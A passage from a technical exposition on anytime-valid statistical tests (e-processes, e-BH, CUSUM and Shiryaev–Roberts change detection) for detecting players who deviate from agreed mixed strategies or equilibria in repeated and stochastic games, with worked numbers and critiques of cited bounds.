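If the test is still running at round n, the log-evidence must be below ln(1/α). The proof splits the log-evidence into its drift, n · KL(q‖p), and three disturbances: the evidence lost by having to estimate q, the random variation in the logarithm of the estimated probabilities, and the random variation in the logarithm of the prescribed ones. Once n exceeds 5 · ln(1/α)/KL(q‖p), the drift alone is more than five times the threshold. The test can then continue only if the disturbances have cancelled most of the drift, and the probability of this falls almost exponentially with n.

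The expected detection time is the sum of P(τ ≥ n) over all rounds n. Capitaine and colleagues bound this probability by 1 for the first 5 · ln(1/α)/KL(q‖p) rounds, then replace the divergence with a multiple of ε² to get the first term of the bound. The rest of the sum gives the second term. Its slowest-decaying part falls roughly like e^(−n·ε⁴/ln n), so the sum is of order 1/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors. They absorb these factors by raising the exponent from 4 to 5.

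The bound is far too loose to predict a delay. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the first term alone is about 3,000 rounds, twenty times the 149 rounds needed by an observer who knows q. A factor of five comes from waiting until the drift is five times the threshold. Another factor of four comes from bounding the divergence in terms of ε², where Pinsker's inequality would allow a constant of 2.5 instead of 10 in the first term.

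The second term is usually much larger. For a fair coin and ε = 0.1 it equals about 169,000 · C, so it exceeds the first term unless C is below 0.02. It does not depend on α, and halving ε multiplies it by 32 but multiplies the first term by only 4. For small ε, the bound therefore suggests that α hardly affects the detection time. In the running example, however, the expected time more than doubles when α falls from 0.05 to 0.001 if the observer knows q.

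The power of five is an artifact of the proof, in which Capitaine and colleagues bound the variation in the two logarithms separately and treat each as having a fixed size. But the evidence depends only on the difference between the logarithms, which varies less and less as q approaches p. When the bound accounts for this, the time to detect small deviations is of order 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

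The constant C is also less universal than stated. One lemma in the appendix lets its constants depend on K and on the smallest probability in q, and the proof divides by the fourth power of that probability. If the player's least likely action has probability 1%, this division contributes a factor of 100 million. The result is meant to cover all deviations beyond ε at once, including strategies with arbitrarily small probabilities, so no single C follows from the argument as written. Another lemma assumes in passing that the player has at least ten actions. Finally, the test for a game with N players uses the threshold N/α, which adds ln N to the required log-evidence, but the bound omits this term.

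The inequality derived above for the plug-in process avoids these problems for deviations within the support of p, because it depends on q only through KL(q‖p), which Pinsker's inequality bounds from below. For a coin that should be fair, with α = 0.05, the expected detection time is at most 492 rounds for every fixed deviation of at least 0.1. The inequality therefore still gives the finite limit on expected detection time that Capitaine and colleagues need for these deviations, and the limit is much smaller.

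They also argue that their test is asymptotically optimal because the probability of missing the deviator after n rounds shrinks like e^(−n·KL(q‖p)). But they show only that this probability goes to zero, not how fast. The plug-in test is still optimal in another sense, because its expected detection time approaches the lower bound as α shrinks.

### Small deviations of unknown size

The formula ln(1/α)/KL(q‖p) describes what happens when q stays fixed and α shrinks. If α stays fixed and the deviation shrinks instead, an observer who does not know its size has to wait longer than the formula suggests. R. H. Farrell showed in 1964, for certain standard families of distributions, that the expected detection time must then grow at least as fast as a constant multiple of

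(1/KL(q‖p)) · ln ln( 1/√KL(q‖p) ).

Agrawal and colleagues extend this to much more general hypotheses. Testing for deviations from an agreed mixed strategy is one of the simplest cases, because the null hypothesis contains only one distribution.

A test for deviations of every size must divide its allowed probability of a false accusation, α, among them. Suppose a test detects each deviation on a list within c/KL(q‖p) rounds on average, with the same c throughout. Smaller deviations take longer to detect, so if each deviation is sufficiently smaller than the one before, each has its own period in which detection is likely. Agrawal and colleagues show that, in each such period, the test also accuses an honest player with probability at least ¼ · e^(−2c). The periods do not overlap, so these probabilities add up, and a long enough list would push their total above α.

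To keep the total below α, c must increase along the list, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a deviation's position. If each deviation is a fixed fraction of the previous one, a deviation of size ε is at position about ln(1/ε), so c must grow like ln ln(1/ε). This growth rate is closely related to the law of the iterated logarithm.

An observer can detect a particular deviation, such as 0.501/0.499, quickly by putting a fixed share of the stake on it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that such exceptions are rare. In a sequence of deviations whose divergence shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, the number of exceptions among the first N grows more slowly than any positive power of N. The extra factor can also disappear if the observer can learn the correct alternative from the data. In one of their examples, the first observation identifies both the null distribution and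 the only possible deviation from it, so the observer can bet on that deviation from then on.

The double logarithm grows very slowly as ε shrinks. For deviations from a fair coin, it is 0.67 when ε is 0.1, 1.88 when ε is 0.001 and 2.60 when ε is one in a million. The uniform mixture has a larger loss because its loss grows with ln n. At α = 0.05, its detection time is about 1.7 times that of an observer who knows q when ε is 0.1, 2.5 times when ε is 0.01 and 3.3 times when ε is 0.001.

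Mixtures that put more of the stake close to p can do better. In 1974, Robbins and David Siegmund found one for normally distributed data that achieves the best possible rates both as α shrinks and as the deviation shrinks. For distributions over finitely many outcomes, which include mixed strategies, Agrawal and colleagues credit Oufkir and colleagues (2021) with a test that needs on the order of (1/ε²) · ln ln(1/ε) observations, and with a matching lower bound. An observer who chooses a smallest deviation worth detecting can ignore smaller ones, which limits the extra factor.

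## Monitoring many players, and testing equilibrium through payoffs

An observer who tests several players at once risks falsely accusing each honest one. If 20 honest players act independently and each test has a 5% chance of a false accusation, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep the overall chance below α, the observer can raise the threshold for each player from 1/α to N/α, where N is the number of players.

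By Ville's inequality, an honest player's evidence reaches N/α with probability at most α/N. This is a Bonferroni correction, so the probability that at least one honest player's evidence reaches that threshold is at most α, even if the players' actions are correlated.

The higher threshold adds only ln N to the log-evidence required. If the observer knows q in the running example, this adds 34 rounds to the expected detection time for two players, 149 for 20 players and 343 for 1,000. The observer can also divide α unequally. With 20 players and α = 0.05, an equal split sets the threshold at 400 for each player, but an observer who reserves half of α for one suspect needs evidence of only 40 against that player.

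To test whether any of the N players has deviated, the observer can average their e-processes and reject when the average reaches 1/α. This test is never slower than waiting for a single player's e-process to reach N/α, because the average is then at least 1/α. However, it does not show who deviated.

If honest players draw independently, the observer can also multiply all the players' evidence together. If all 20 players use 0.6/0.4, the product reaches 20 in about nine rounds on average. If only one does, the other 19 reduce the product faster than the deviator increases it, and the test will probably never reject.

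### Limiting the share of false accusations

The threshold N/α protects against even one false accusation. An observer who monitors hundreds of players may accept a few errors if most accusations are correct. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of accusations that are false, counting the share as zero when the observer accuses nobody. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced it in 1995 with a procedure based on p-values. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the procedure to e-values. Their version, called e-BH, has three steps:

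1. Rank the players from the largest e-value to the smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least N/(kα).
3. Accuse the first k players.

With 20 players and α = 0.05, accusing one player requires an e-value of at least 400, accusing five requires at least 80 for each, and accusing all 20 requires at least 20 for each.

To see why this keeps the FDR at or below α, suppose the procedure accuses k players. Each of them has an e-value e of at least N/(kα), so 1/k is at most e · α/N. Each honest player among the accused adds 1/k to the share of accusations that are false, so that share is at most α/N times the sum of the honest players' e-values. There are at most N honest players, and each one's e-value has an expectation of at most 1, so the expected share, which is the FDR, is at most α.

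The proof only requires adding expectations, so it holds however the e-values depend on each other. The p-value procedure can exceed its limit under some kinds of dependence. Correcting for the worst case requires dividing α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 3.6 for 20 players.

Wang and Ramdas give the example of a researcher looking for skilled traders. The null hypothesis for each trader is that they make no profit on average, and the e-value is the current value of 1 unit of money initially invested with that trader. Traders respond to the same market and keep changing their strategies, which makes p-values hard to calculate, but e-BH still works.

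When everyone is honest, every accusation is false, so the FDR equals the chance of making any accusation. Controlling the FDR therefore differs from controlling the chance of any false accusation only when some players deviate. Suppose ten of 20 players are deviators with overwhelming evidence against them. Accusing an eleventh player then takes an e-value of only 36, and the chance of accusing at least one of the ten honest players can be as high as 27.5%. This may be acceptable if an accusation only leads to an investigation, but N/α is the safer threshold if it leads directly to punishment.

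### Stopping when the evidence comes from several players

An observer can apply e-BH after every round and stop, for example, at the first accusation. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that this stopping rule depends on every player's actions. Each player's e-process must therefore have an expectation of at most 1 even when the decision to stop uses information about the other players.

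In their counterexample, one player's actions reveal another player's next coin toss. The observer bets on the second player with a ticket that pays 1.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails. After the first round, the observer knows how the second toss will land and continues only if it will land heads. Although the coin is fair, the observer's average wealth at stopping is 1.25.

The chance of ever reaching N/α is unaffected, so the simple threshold remains valid, but the FDR under e-BH can rise by up to the same factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Wang and colleagues prove that this increase does not occur if each round's actions are independent of all earlier rounds, even if players' actions within a round are correlated. Their proof uses this independence only for the honest player under test, so deviators may react to earlier rounds. An honest player who draws each action afresh meets the condition, but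 may not if they draw a week's actions in advance and let another player see the list.

More data can also make e-BH withdraw accusations. With two players and α = 0.05, it accuses both when the evidence against each is at least 20. If the evidence is 25 against each and then falls to 15 against one, e-BH accuses neither. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that an observer should never lose an accusation by collecting more data. Applying e-BH to the highest evidence reached against each player would prevent such losses, but in their simulated counterexample it raises the FDR to about 1.08α.

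Tavyrikov and colleagues restore the guarantee by replacing each peak with a smaller number, such as its square root minus 1. This weakens the evidence considerably, since a peak of 441 becomes 20. The threshold N/α needs no adjustment, because Ville's inequality already covers each player's entire history.

A newer procedure, *closed e-BH*, can accuse more players on the same evidence. In *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025), the observer calculates the average e-value for every group of players. The observer may accuse a set of players if every group's average is at least 1/α times the share of the accused who belong to that group. Suppose there are only two players, with e-values of 30 and 10, and α = 0.05. Ordinary e-BH accuses neither. The closed procedure accuses both, because each player makes up half the accused and needs an e-value of only 10, while the pair needs an average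 of 20, which it has.

*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proves that this procedure never makes fewer accusations than e-BH. *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (2026) describes a modification that lets the observer choose the target rate after seeing the data. In exchange, the guarantee becomes relative, meaning that the false share of accusations divided by the reported rate is at most 1 on average.

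### Testing for equilibrium without knowing the strategies

So far the observer has needed to know the prescribed strategy p. Gauthier and colleagues ask instead whether play is consistent with a Nash equilibrium that the observer may not know. Their observer knows the payoff functions and sees every action. After each round, the observer calculates what each player would have earned from each alternative action if everyone else had acted as they did. For a given player and alternative, let

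X = (payoff from the action taken) − (payoff from the alternative).

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so X lies between −1 and 1. In equilibrium, no alternative does better on average, so the mean of X is at least 0. The observer can bet against this with a ticket that pays

1 − λX,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The payout is never negative and averages at most 1 in equilibrium. Wealth from repeated bets is therefore a supermartingale, provided the players draw each round's actions independently of earlier rounds. The observer runs one such e-process for every player and every alternative. Mixed alternatives need no separate tests, because the gain from a mixture is an average of the gains from its actions.

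To keep the chance of any false alarm below α, the observer sets the threshold b to the total number of actions across all players, divided by α. Matching pennies has two players with two actions each, so for α = 0.05, b = 4/0.05 = 80.

The choice of λ depends on the missed gain. Suppose some player would earn at least η more per round from an alternative, so that the mean of X is at most −η. The evidence grows most slowly when X is always −1 or 1 and its mean is exactly −η, which makes the probability of −1 equal to (1 + η)/2. The average log-growth is then

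(1 + η)/2 · ln(1 + λ) + (1 − η)/2 · ln(1 − λ),

which is highest at λ = η. This is the Kelly bet for a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + η)/2.

An observer who does not know η can spread the initial stake evenly over all values of λ between 0 and 1. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the expected detection time is then at most

12 · (ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)) / η².

For η = 0.1 and b = 80, this is about 10,200 rounds. If the observer knows η, the limit falls to 9 · (ln b + ln(1 + η))/η², or about 4,000 rounds.

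Both limits are loose. When λ = η = 0.1, the log-evidence grows by at least 0.0050 per round on average, even in the worst case. Wald's identity then gives an expected detection time of at most 894 rounds, less than a quarter of the limit for known η. The uniform mixture is also much faster than its bound in the matching-pennies example below, where detection takes roughly 600 rounds.

The same approach works for other claims about averages. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) uses a closely related martingale test to detect AI providers that misreport the number of tokens (the units of text they bill for).

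### What an alarm shows

The test raises an alarm on a player who missed a profitable alternative, and this may not be the player who deviated. Suppose Even, who wins when the pennies match, shows heads with probability 0.6, while Odd plays 0.5/0.5 as agreed. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Even wins half the time whatever she shows, so no alternative would raise her payoff. Odd, however, could win 60% of the time by always showing tails, a gain of 0.1. The test therefore raises the alarm on Odd's e-process, although Odd played as agreed.

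Punishing Odd for this would be a mistake. The observer can find the deviator only by comparing each player's actions with a prescribed strategy.

Testing the actions directly is also faster than testing payoffs. In rounds where Odd shows tails, the action taken and the alternative are the same, so X = 0 and the observer learns nothing. Even with the best λ for this case, 0.2, the log-evidence grows by only 0.0101 per round, exactly half the growth from betting on Even's actions. Detection through payoffs takes about 435 rounds, while an observer who knows both the prescribed strategy and q and tests the actions needs about 183, using the threshold of 40 for two players.

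The payoff test can also miss a broken agreement. If two drivers agree to keep right but both keep left, neither would gain by switching alone, so the test detects nothing. Players who coordinate through a shared signal may also pass, because the test does not check whether they randomise independently. Gauthier and colleagues note that the same method applies to *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which allows such coordination and requires only that no player would do better on average by switching to a fixed action.

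Conversely, honest players can fail the payoff test. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players may agree to cooperate under threat of punishment. The test rejects even if both keep the agreement, because each would earn more in the current round by defecting. It is therefore unsuitable for agreements that rely on future punishment to deter players from taking immediate gains.

### A fixed-sample test of equilibrium

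Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, had already developed a test for a fixed number of rounds. The observer records how often each player took each action, treats these frequencies as the players' strategies, and checks whether anyone could gain much by switching. To separate exact equilibria from play in which someone could gain more than η, the observer accepts if the largest gain calculated from the frequencies is at most η/2.

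For n players with m actions each, their guarantee requires more than

(72/η²) · ( ln(m + 1) + ln n + ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 24 )

rounds, and both error probabilities are then at most α. With two players, two actions, η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 74,000 rounds. For coarse correlated equilibrium, the corresponding number is (8/η²) · ln(mn/α), or about 3,500.

The second figure, 3,500 rounds, is the better comparison with the sequential test, because both methods then check the same condition. It is below that test's two bounds, 4,000 and 10,200 rounds, and above the worst-case figure of 894. But those are limits on an average, whereas 3,500 rounds are enough to catch at least 95% of deviations. The main advantage of the sequential test is that the observer can check after every round and stop early if the missed gain is large.

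Gauthier and colleagues also say that their test needs less information because the earlier one requires knowing the players' joint strategy. This is inaccurate, because Babichenko and colleagues assume that the observer cannot see the strategies, and they estimate the strategies from the players' actions. Both methods require knowing the payoffs from actions that players did not take.

In both tests, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of players and actions. Testing whether everyone's actions follow a prescribed joint distribution takes many more rounds, because the number needed grows with the square root of the number of possible action combinations. With 20 players and two actions each, there are about a million combinations.

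In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by departing from the recommendations. Gauthier and colleagues report a detection time that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, m, whereas the earlier test needs on the order of m · ln m rounds. But Babichenko and colleagues prove that, for some two-player games, every test needs at least √(m/2) rounds, even to detect a missed gain of ½ with error probabilities of 25%. In those games, the gain comes from many small changes, each in response to a different recommendation. The logarithmic rate can therefore hold only when replacing a single recommended action with one alternative gains the player at least η.

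### Experiments with missed gains

In their first experiment, Gauthier and colleagues simulate a game with two players and two actions each, in which both players deviate and each misses a gain of about 0.033 per round. With α = 0.2 and without e-BH, an alarm requires one of the four e-processes to reach 20. Under e-BH, two that reach 10 at the same time are also enough. Over 300 runs, e-BH detected the deviation about 1.15 times as fast on average and was never slower. When both players followed the equilibrium, three of 300 runs produced a false alarm within 4,000 rounds.

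In equilibrium the FDR equals the chance of any alarm, so when used to test equilibrium, e-BH is just as strict, although Gauthier and colleagues describe it as less strict. A test based on the average of all the e-processes never rejects later than e-BH and can reject sooner, because whenever e-BH rejects k hypotheses, the e-processes for those k are enough to bring the average to 1/α.

The experiments also show that λ = η can be far too cautious. In one variant with η = 0.1, X is 0 in 80% of rounds, −0.6 in about 18% and 0.5 in about 2%. Losing bets are so rare that the log-evidence grows 3.6 times as fast with λ = 0.4 as with λ = 0.1. The rule λ = η is optimal only in the worst case, where nearly half of all bets lose.

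In a larger experiment, 20 players play rock-paper-scissors against one another. Fifteen play uniformly and five choose rock 60% of the time, which makes paper more profitable for everyone. The table gives the average detection time over 200 runs of up to 3,000 rounds, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. In the screened versions, the observer uses the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most suspicious of the 60 hypotheses and tests only those on later rounds.

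| Procedure | All 60 hypotheses | Ten hypotheses after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Control of any false alarm | 2,025 | 1,438 |
| e-BH | 1,248 | 802 |

Screening uses separate rounds, so it does not bias the test, though it may discard a real deviation. As in matching pennies, most alarms concerned the honest players, who could each have gained about 0.053 per round by always choosing paper.

An observer who knew that everyone should play uniformly could have bet on the players' actions instead. At the same α, betting on the right bias would detect a given rock-favouring player in a little over 30 rounds on average and correctly identify the deviator. Much of the difference in speed comes from setting the payoff test's λ at 0.05, which lets the evidence grow by only about 0.26% per round on average.

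### Games in which the situation changes

In many games, the right action depends on the current situation. A *stochastic game* has a set of states, and the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state. A *policy* gives a mixed strategy for each state. To test for equilibrium, the observer would need to know how the game would have continued after every alternative action, which is usually impractical. Gauthier and colleagues therefore test whether each player follows a given policy.

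The bet is again a likelihood ratio. If the policy prescribes the mixed strategy p(· | s) in state s and the suspected one is q(· | s), the observer multiplies the evidence each round by

q(a | s) / p(a | s),

where a is the action taken. An honest player draws from p(· | s) once the state is known, so the expected multiplier is 1 in every state. The observer does not need to know how the game moves between states. With N players, the threshold is again N/α.

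The speed of detection depends on how much time the game spends in states where the two policies differ. Let D be the KL divergence between them, averaged over the long-run share of rounds in each state when the player uses q. Let C be the largest absolute value of the log-likelihood ratio for any action. Gauthier and colleagues state that, if the game starts in its long-run distribution over states, the expected detection time is at most

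(ln(N/α) + C) / D.

This is not true in general, because the proof assumes that the state in each round is independent of earlier rounds. Suppose a game with one player under test has two states and switches between them with probability 1/1,000 each round. In the first state, the player uses 0.6/0.4 instead of 0.5/0.5, and in the second, the player uses 0.5/0.5. For α = 0.05, the stated limit is 320 rounds. But half of all games start in the second state, where the observer sees no deviation for 1,000 rounds on average, so the expected detection time is at least 500 rounds.

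A correct limit needs an extra term for how slowly the game moves between states. This term matters less as α shrinks, and it does not affect the guarantee against false accusations.

Gauthier and colleagues test the method in a simplified football game on a 5×4 grid. An attacker tries to carry the ball past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. The prescribed policy is close to an equilibrium, with a little random play added so that every action has a probability of at least 1%. The deviating attacker mixes in a timid policy, which takes most of the probability of advancing and gives it to retreating or waiting. They tried five shares of the timid policy, from 5% to 50%, with 150 runs each. The average detection time was roughly proportional to one over the square of the share. This supports the predicted rate but not the constant in the bound, because they fitted the theoretical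 curve to the result for the largest share.

In a second experiment, three predators on a 10×10 grid are supposed to move at random, but one sometimes heads for the prey. The observer does not know how often, and so splits the stake equally among five possible shares of chasing, from 10% to 90%. Detection time followed the same inverse-square pattern. In one example with a true share of 60%, which was not one of the five, the evidence passed 20 after eight moves.

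The observer has to keep the money for each of the five bets separate. An appendix to the paper gives a different version for repeated games, in which the observer averages the likelihood ratios within each round and then multiplies the averages. This is the same as betting on one fixed average strategy, so the observer never learns which deviation fits the record. If the candidates are 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 with equal weights, the average is a fair coin, every multiplier is 1, and the test can never reject.

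Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff test requires the payoffs from actions not taken, which may call for a model of the game, while the policy test requires a known policy. Either requirement could be hard to meet in the uses they suggest, such as monitoring trading bots and self-driving cars. For their detection times, they also assume that a deviator keeps to the same strategy from the first round, and they leave open how players who learn would respond to being detected.

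## Deviations that begin late, change over time or keep the right frequencies

The plug-in e-process is suited to detecting a player who uses one wrong mixture from the first round. A player who understands the test could keep the overall frequencies correct while making each action predictable, or play honestly for a long time and deviate later. The limit on false accusations still holds, because it concerns only honest players, but the test can take much longer to detect these deviators or never detect them.

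### Right frequencies in the wrong order

Suppose a player who should mix 0.5/0.5 strictly alternates heads and tails. After 100 rounds the record contains exactly 50 heads. An honest player produces that count with probability 8.0%, while the uniform mixture gives it probability 1/101, so the evidence is 0.12. By this test, the record is strong support for honesty, although an opponent who noticed the pattern could win every round. If the alternation continues, the evidence falls to 0.04 after 1,000 rounds.

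The runs test would reject this record, but it is valid only if the number of rounds is fixed in advance. For an anytime-valid version, the observer can predict each action from the previous one, keeping separate counts for rounds that follow heads and rounds that follow tails and using the same add-one estimate for each. The table shows the result for a player who starts with heads and then alternates.

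| Round | Action | Estimate for that action | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | heads, tails, heads | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | tails | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | heads | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 6 | tails | 3/4 | 1.50 | 2.67 |
| 7 | heads | 3/4 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 8 | tails | 4/5 | 1.60 | 6.40 |
| 9 | heads | 4/5 | 1.60 | 10.24 |
| 10 | tails | 5/6 | 1.67 | 17.07 |
| 11 | heads | 5/6 | 1.67 | 28.44 |

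At α = 0.05, the test rejects in round 11. It is valid because its estimates depend only on earlier rounds, as in the plug-in process. Gauthier and colleagues use a test with the same structure for stochastic games, where the state takes the place of the previous action.

The extra flexibility makes the test slower against a player who simply favours heads, because the observer now has two proportions to learn. Detecting the 0.6/0.4 player takes about 330 rounds instead of 250. An observer who doesn't know which kind of deviation to expect can split the stake equally between the two methods, which at worst halves the evidence from either. The combined test detects the alternating player in round 12, one round later than the more flexible test alone, and the 0.6/0.4 player at most about 40 rounds later than the plug-in process alone.

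Detecting some patterns requires a longer memory. A player who repeats heads, heads, tails, tails plays heads and tails equally often after heads, so the previous action alone does not help predict the next one. A test that predicts from the last two actions rejects in round 15. When there are two possible actions, a predictor with a memory of m rounds must estimate 2ᵐ separate proportions, so it learns slowly when m is large. The observer can split the stake across memory lengths, with half on no memory, a quarter on one round, an eighth on two, and so on. The combined test will eventually detect any fixed pattern with a finite memory. It detects the heads, heads, tails, tails pattern in round 19.

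Real players' patterns are usually much weaker. In the tennis data of Gauriot and colleagues, the average professional man's successive choices have a correlation of −0.086. A player who mixes evenly with that correlation switches 54.3% of the time. An observer who knew this figure would still need about 810 rounds on average to reach evidence of 20.

No predictor is best against every pattern, but a poor guess lowers the chance of detection without raising the risk of wrongly flagging an honest player.

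### How a long honest record protects a deviator

If the player mixes fairly for 1,000 rounds and then switches to 0.6/0.4, the plug-in process detects the deviation roughly 720 rounds after the switch, compared with 250 rounds if the player had deviated from the start.

One reason is that the observer lost money while the player was honest. After 500 heads in 1,000 rounds the evidence is 0.04, so it must grow by a factor of 500 to reach 20. The other is that the estimate responds slowly. After 100 rounds of biased play, the whole record contains on average 560 heads in 1,100 rounds, so the observer bets on a heads probability of only 0.509. The log-evidence then grows by 0.0035 per round, about a sixth of the rate for an observer who bets on 0.6. Capitaine and colleagues acknowledge that their test has this weakness, since a player whose history strongly supports the null hypothesis can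 deviate without being detected quickly. As an alternative, they propose testing each batch of rounds separately and ignoring earlier batches.

The delay grows roughly with the square root of the honest period. After h honest rounds and d biased ones, the record has on average 0.1·d more heads than it should. Ignoring the loss from estimation, the log-evidence is about

2 · (0.1·d)² / (h + d).

When h is large, d must grow in proportion to √h to keep this at a given level, and slightly faster if we include the estimation loss.

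Knowing q does not help if the observer doesn't know when the deviation will begin. An observer who bets on 0.6/0.4 from the first round loses an average of 0.0204 in log-wealth per honest round. After 1,000 honest rounds, the log-wealth is about −20, and recovering takes about 1,160 rounds of biased play. The plug-in process does better because its bets approach the fair mixture while the player is honest.

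### Restarting the bet every round

The observer can deal with an unknown starting time in the same way as an unknown strategy, by dividing the stake. For each round s, the observer sets aside a share wₛ for a bet that begins in that round and ignores everything earlier. The shares add up to at most 1. If M(s, t) is what a stake of 1 first placed in round s has become by round t, the evidence is

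Dₜ = w₁·M(1, t) + w₂·M(2, t) + … + wₜ·M(t, t).

Every bet is fair and money not yet staked cannot grow, so Dₜ is an e-process and the usual threshold of 1/α still applies. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the drawback is a delay in detection that typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

The logarithm comes from the size of the shares. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, suggest shares proportional to

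1 / ( s · (1 + ln s)² ),

which shrink slowly but still have a finite sum. The share for round 1,001 is then about 1/106,000. The bet that begins there must grow by a factor of 20 · 106,000 before it can trigger a rejection alone. That sounds prohibitive, but it adds only 11.6 to the log-evidence required, and multiplying the honest period by ten adds less than 3 more.

The table gives the approximate number of biased rounds before rejection at α = 0.05, calculated from the average log-evidence. The last column counts only the bet that begins exactly when the player starts to deviate.

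| Honest rounds first | Bet on 0.6/0.4 from round 1 | Plug-in process | Plug-in process, restarted every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 250 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 1,160 | 720 | 860 |
| 10,000 | 10,300 | 2,050 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 101,500 | 6,550 | 1,140 |

The last column overstates the delay, because bets that begin shortly before or after the change also gain wealth. Including them reduces the delay from 860 rounds to roughly 600. The restarted process therefore detects an immediate deviation a little more slowly, but detects one that follows a long honest period much faster.

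For a bet on a fixed strategy, the observer only needs to store the current total. Each round, the observer adds the new share to the total and multiplies the result by the likelihood ratio of the action. The plug-in version takes more work because each starting time needs its own counts. The observer can avoid this by using a short list of candidate strategies and keeping a total for each.

Saha and Ramdas designed their method for the harder case in which nobody specified p and the observer is looking for any change from one unknown distribution to another. They restart the bets against every distribution that the player might have used throughout, and report the smallest total. A player who has used 0.6/0.4 from the first round therefore doesn't count as deviating, because nothing has changed. The average delay in detecting a change is also infinite under a lifetime limit on false alarms,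 because the record after the change could have come from someone who had always used the new mixture, and the test must have a high probability of never accusing that person. These problems disappear when the players have agreed on p. The paper also covers changes in how strongly one action depends on the last, so its method can detect a serial pattern that begins late.

### Change detection and the average run length

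A late deviation is harder to detect than an early one only because the observer has less money set aside to bet on it. If the observer instead stakes a new unit of money in every round, the detection delay no longer depends on when the deviation begins. But the total stake then grows without limit, so the observer's wealth is not an e-process, and an honest player will eventually trigger an alarm.

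Statisticians who work on *change detection* usually accept this. Instead of limiting the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, they set a minimum for the *average run length*, the expected number of rounds before a false alarm when nobody deviates. The approach grew out of control charts, which factories use to notice when a process has gone wrong. Two classical procedures update a running total with the likelihood ratio of each new action, Lₜ = q(Aₜ)/p(Aₜ):

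- The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure*, from the 1960s, uses Rₜ = Lₜ · (Rₜ₋₁ + 1).
- *CUSUM*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses Cₜ = Lₜ · max(Cₜ₋₁, 1).

Both totals start at 0, and a new bet begins in each round. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is the sum of the values of all the bets. The CUSUM total is the value of only the bet that has done best so far, and it restarts from 1 whenever that bet has lost money overall.

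Shin and colleagues generalise both with the *e-detector*, a nonnegative process whose expectation under honest play satisfies

E₀[M_τ] ≤ E₀[τ]

at every stopping time τ. An e-process has a fixed budget of 1, while an e-detector's budget grows by 1 each round. If the observer raises an alarm when the e-detector reaches b, then M_τ is at least b at the alarm, so E₀[τ] ≥ E₀[M_τ] ≥ b. A threshold of 10,000 thus guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 rounds. In the running example the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure comes close to this minimum. Under honest play Rₜ exceeds t as often as it should for a fair game, in the sense that Rₜ − t is a martingale, and Rₜ lies between 10,000 and about 12,000 at the alarm. The average run length must lie in the same range.

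A rule can have a long average run length and still raise many false alarms early. For example, a rule that accuses half of all honest players in round 1 and the rest in round 20,000 has an average run length of about 10,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors exclude such rules, because an e-detector with threshold b raises a false alarm by round t with probability at most t/b. With b = 10,000, at most 10% of honest players face an alarm in the first 1,000 rounds. Conversely, he proves that any rule that satisfies a corresponding bound at every stopping time is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

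### How long change detection takes

With a threshold of 10,000 and q known, the bet that begins at the change must grow to 10,000 if it is to raise the alarm by itself. This takes about

ln(10,000) / KL(q‖p) = 9.21/0.0201 = 457 rounds

on average, whether the player has been honest for ten rounds or a million. Shin and colleagues prove an upper limit of this kind that holds even if the rounds before the change were as misleading as possible. Their formula adds terms for random variation and gives 556 rounds here, while the argument from Wald's identity gives 467.

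The true delay is shorter because of the other bets. If we treat the log-evidence as a continuous random process, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure takes about 240 rounds in its worst case, when the player deviates from the start. CUSUM with the same threshold is never faster, since its total is never larger. But in this example, CUSUM can reach an average run length of 10,000 with a threshold below 200 instead of 10,000, which reduces its delay to about 215 rounds. When both p and q are known, CUSUM with its threshold set to give the required average run length has the smallest possible worst-case delay. Shin and colleagues prefer Shiryaev–Roberts when the observer cannot calculate the exact threshold.

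For very long run lengths γ, the best achievable delay is ln γ/KL(q‖p) to a first approximation. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends this lower bound to cases where the distribution before the change is only partly known. If q is unknown, the observer can average several e-detectors, since the average is also an e-detector. Splitting the stake between 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 adds at most about 34 rounds to the 457.

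Shin and colleagues applied their method to the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that the team initially lost by at least one point per game on average, and looked for a change to winning by more than one point. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten regular seasons), the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

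An average run length of 10,000 protects an honest player much less than a 5% lifetime limit on the probability of a false alarm. In the running example, roughly six in ten honest players would face a false alarm within 10,000 rounds. This may be reasonable if an alarm leads to an inspection and monitoring then restarts, but the weighted e-process is safer if an alarm has permanent consequences. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes the same choice for an observer who monitors many data streams at once.

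### Impact against detectability

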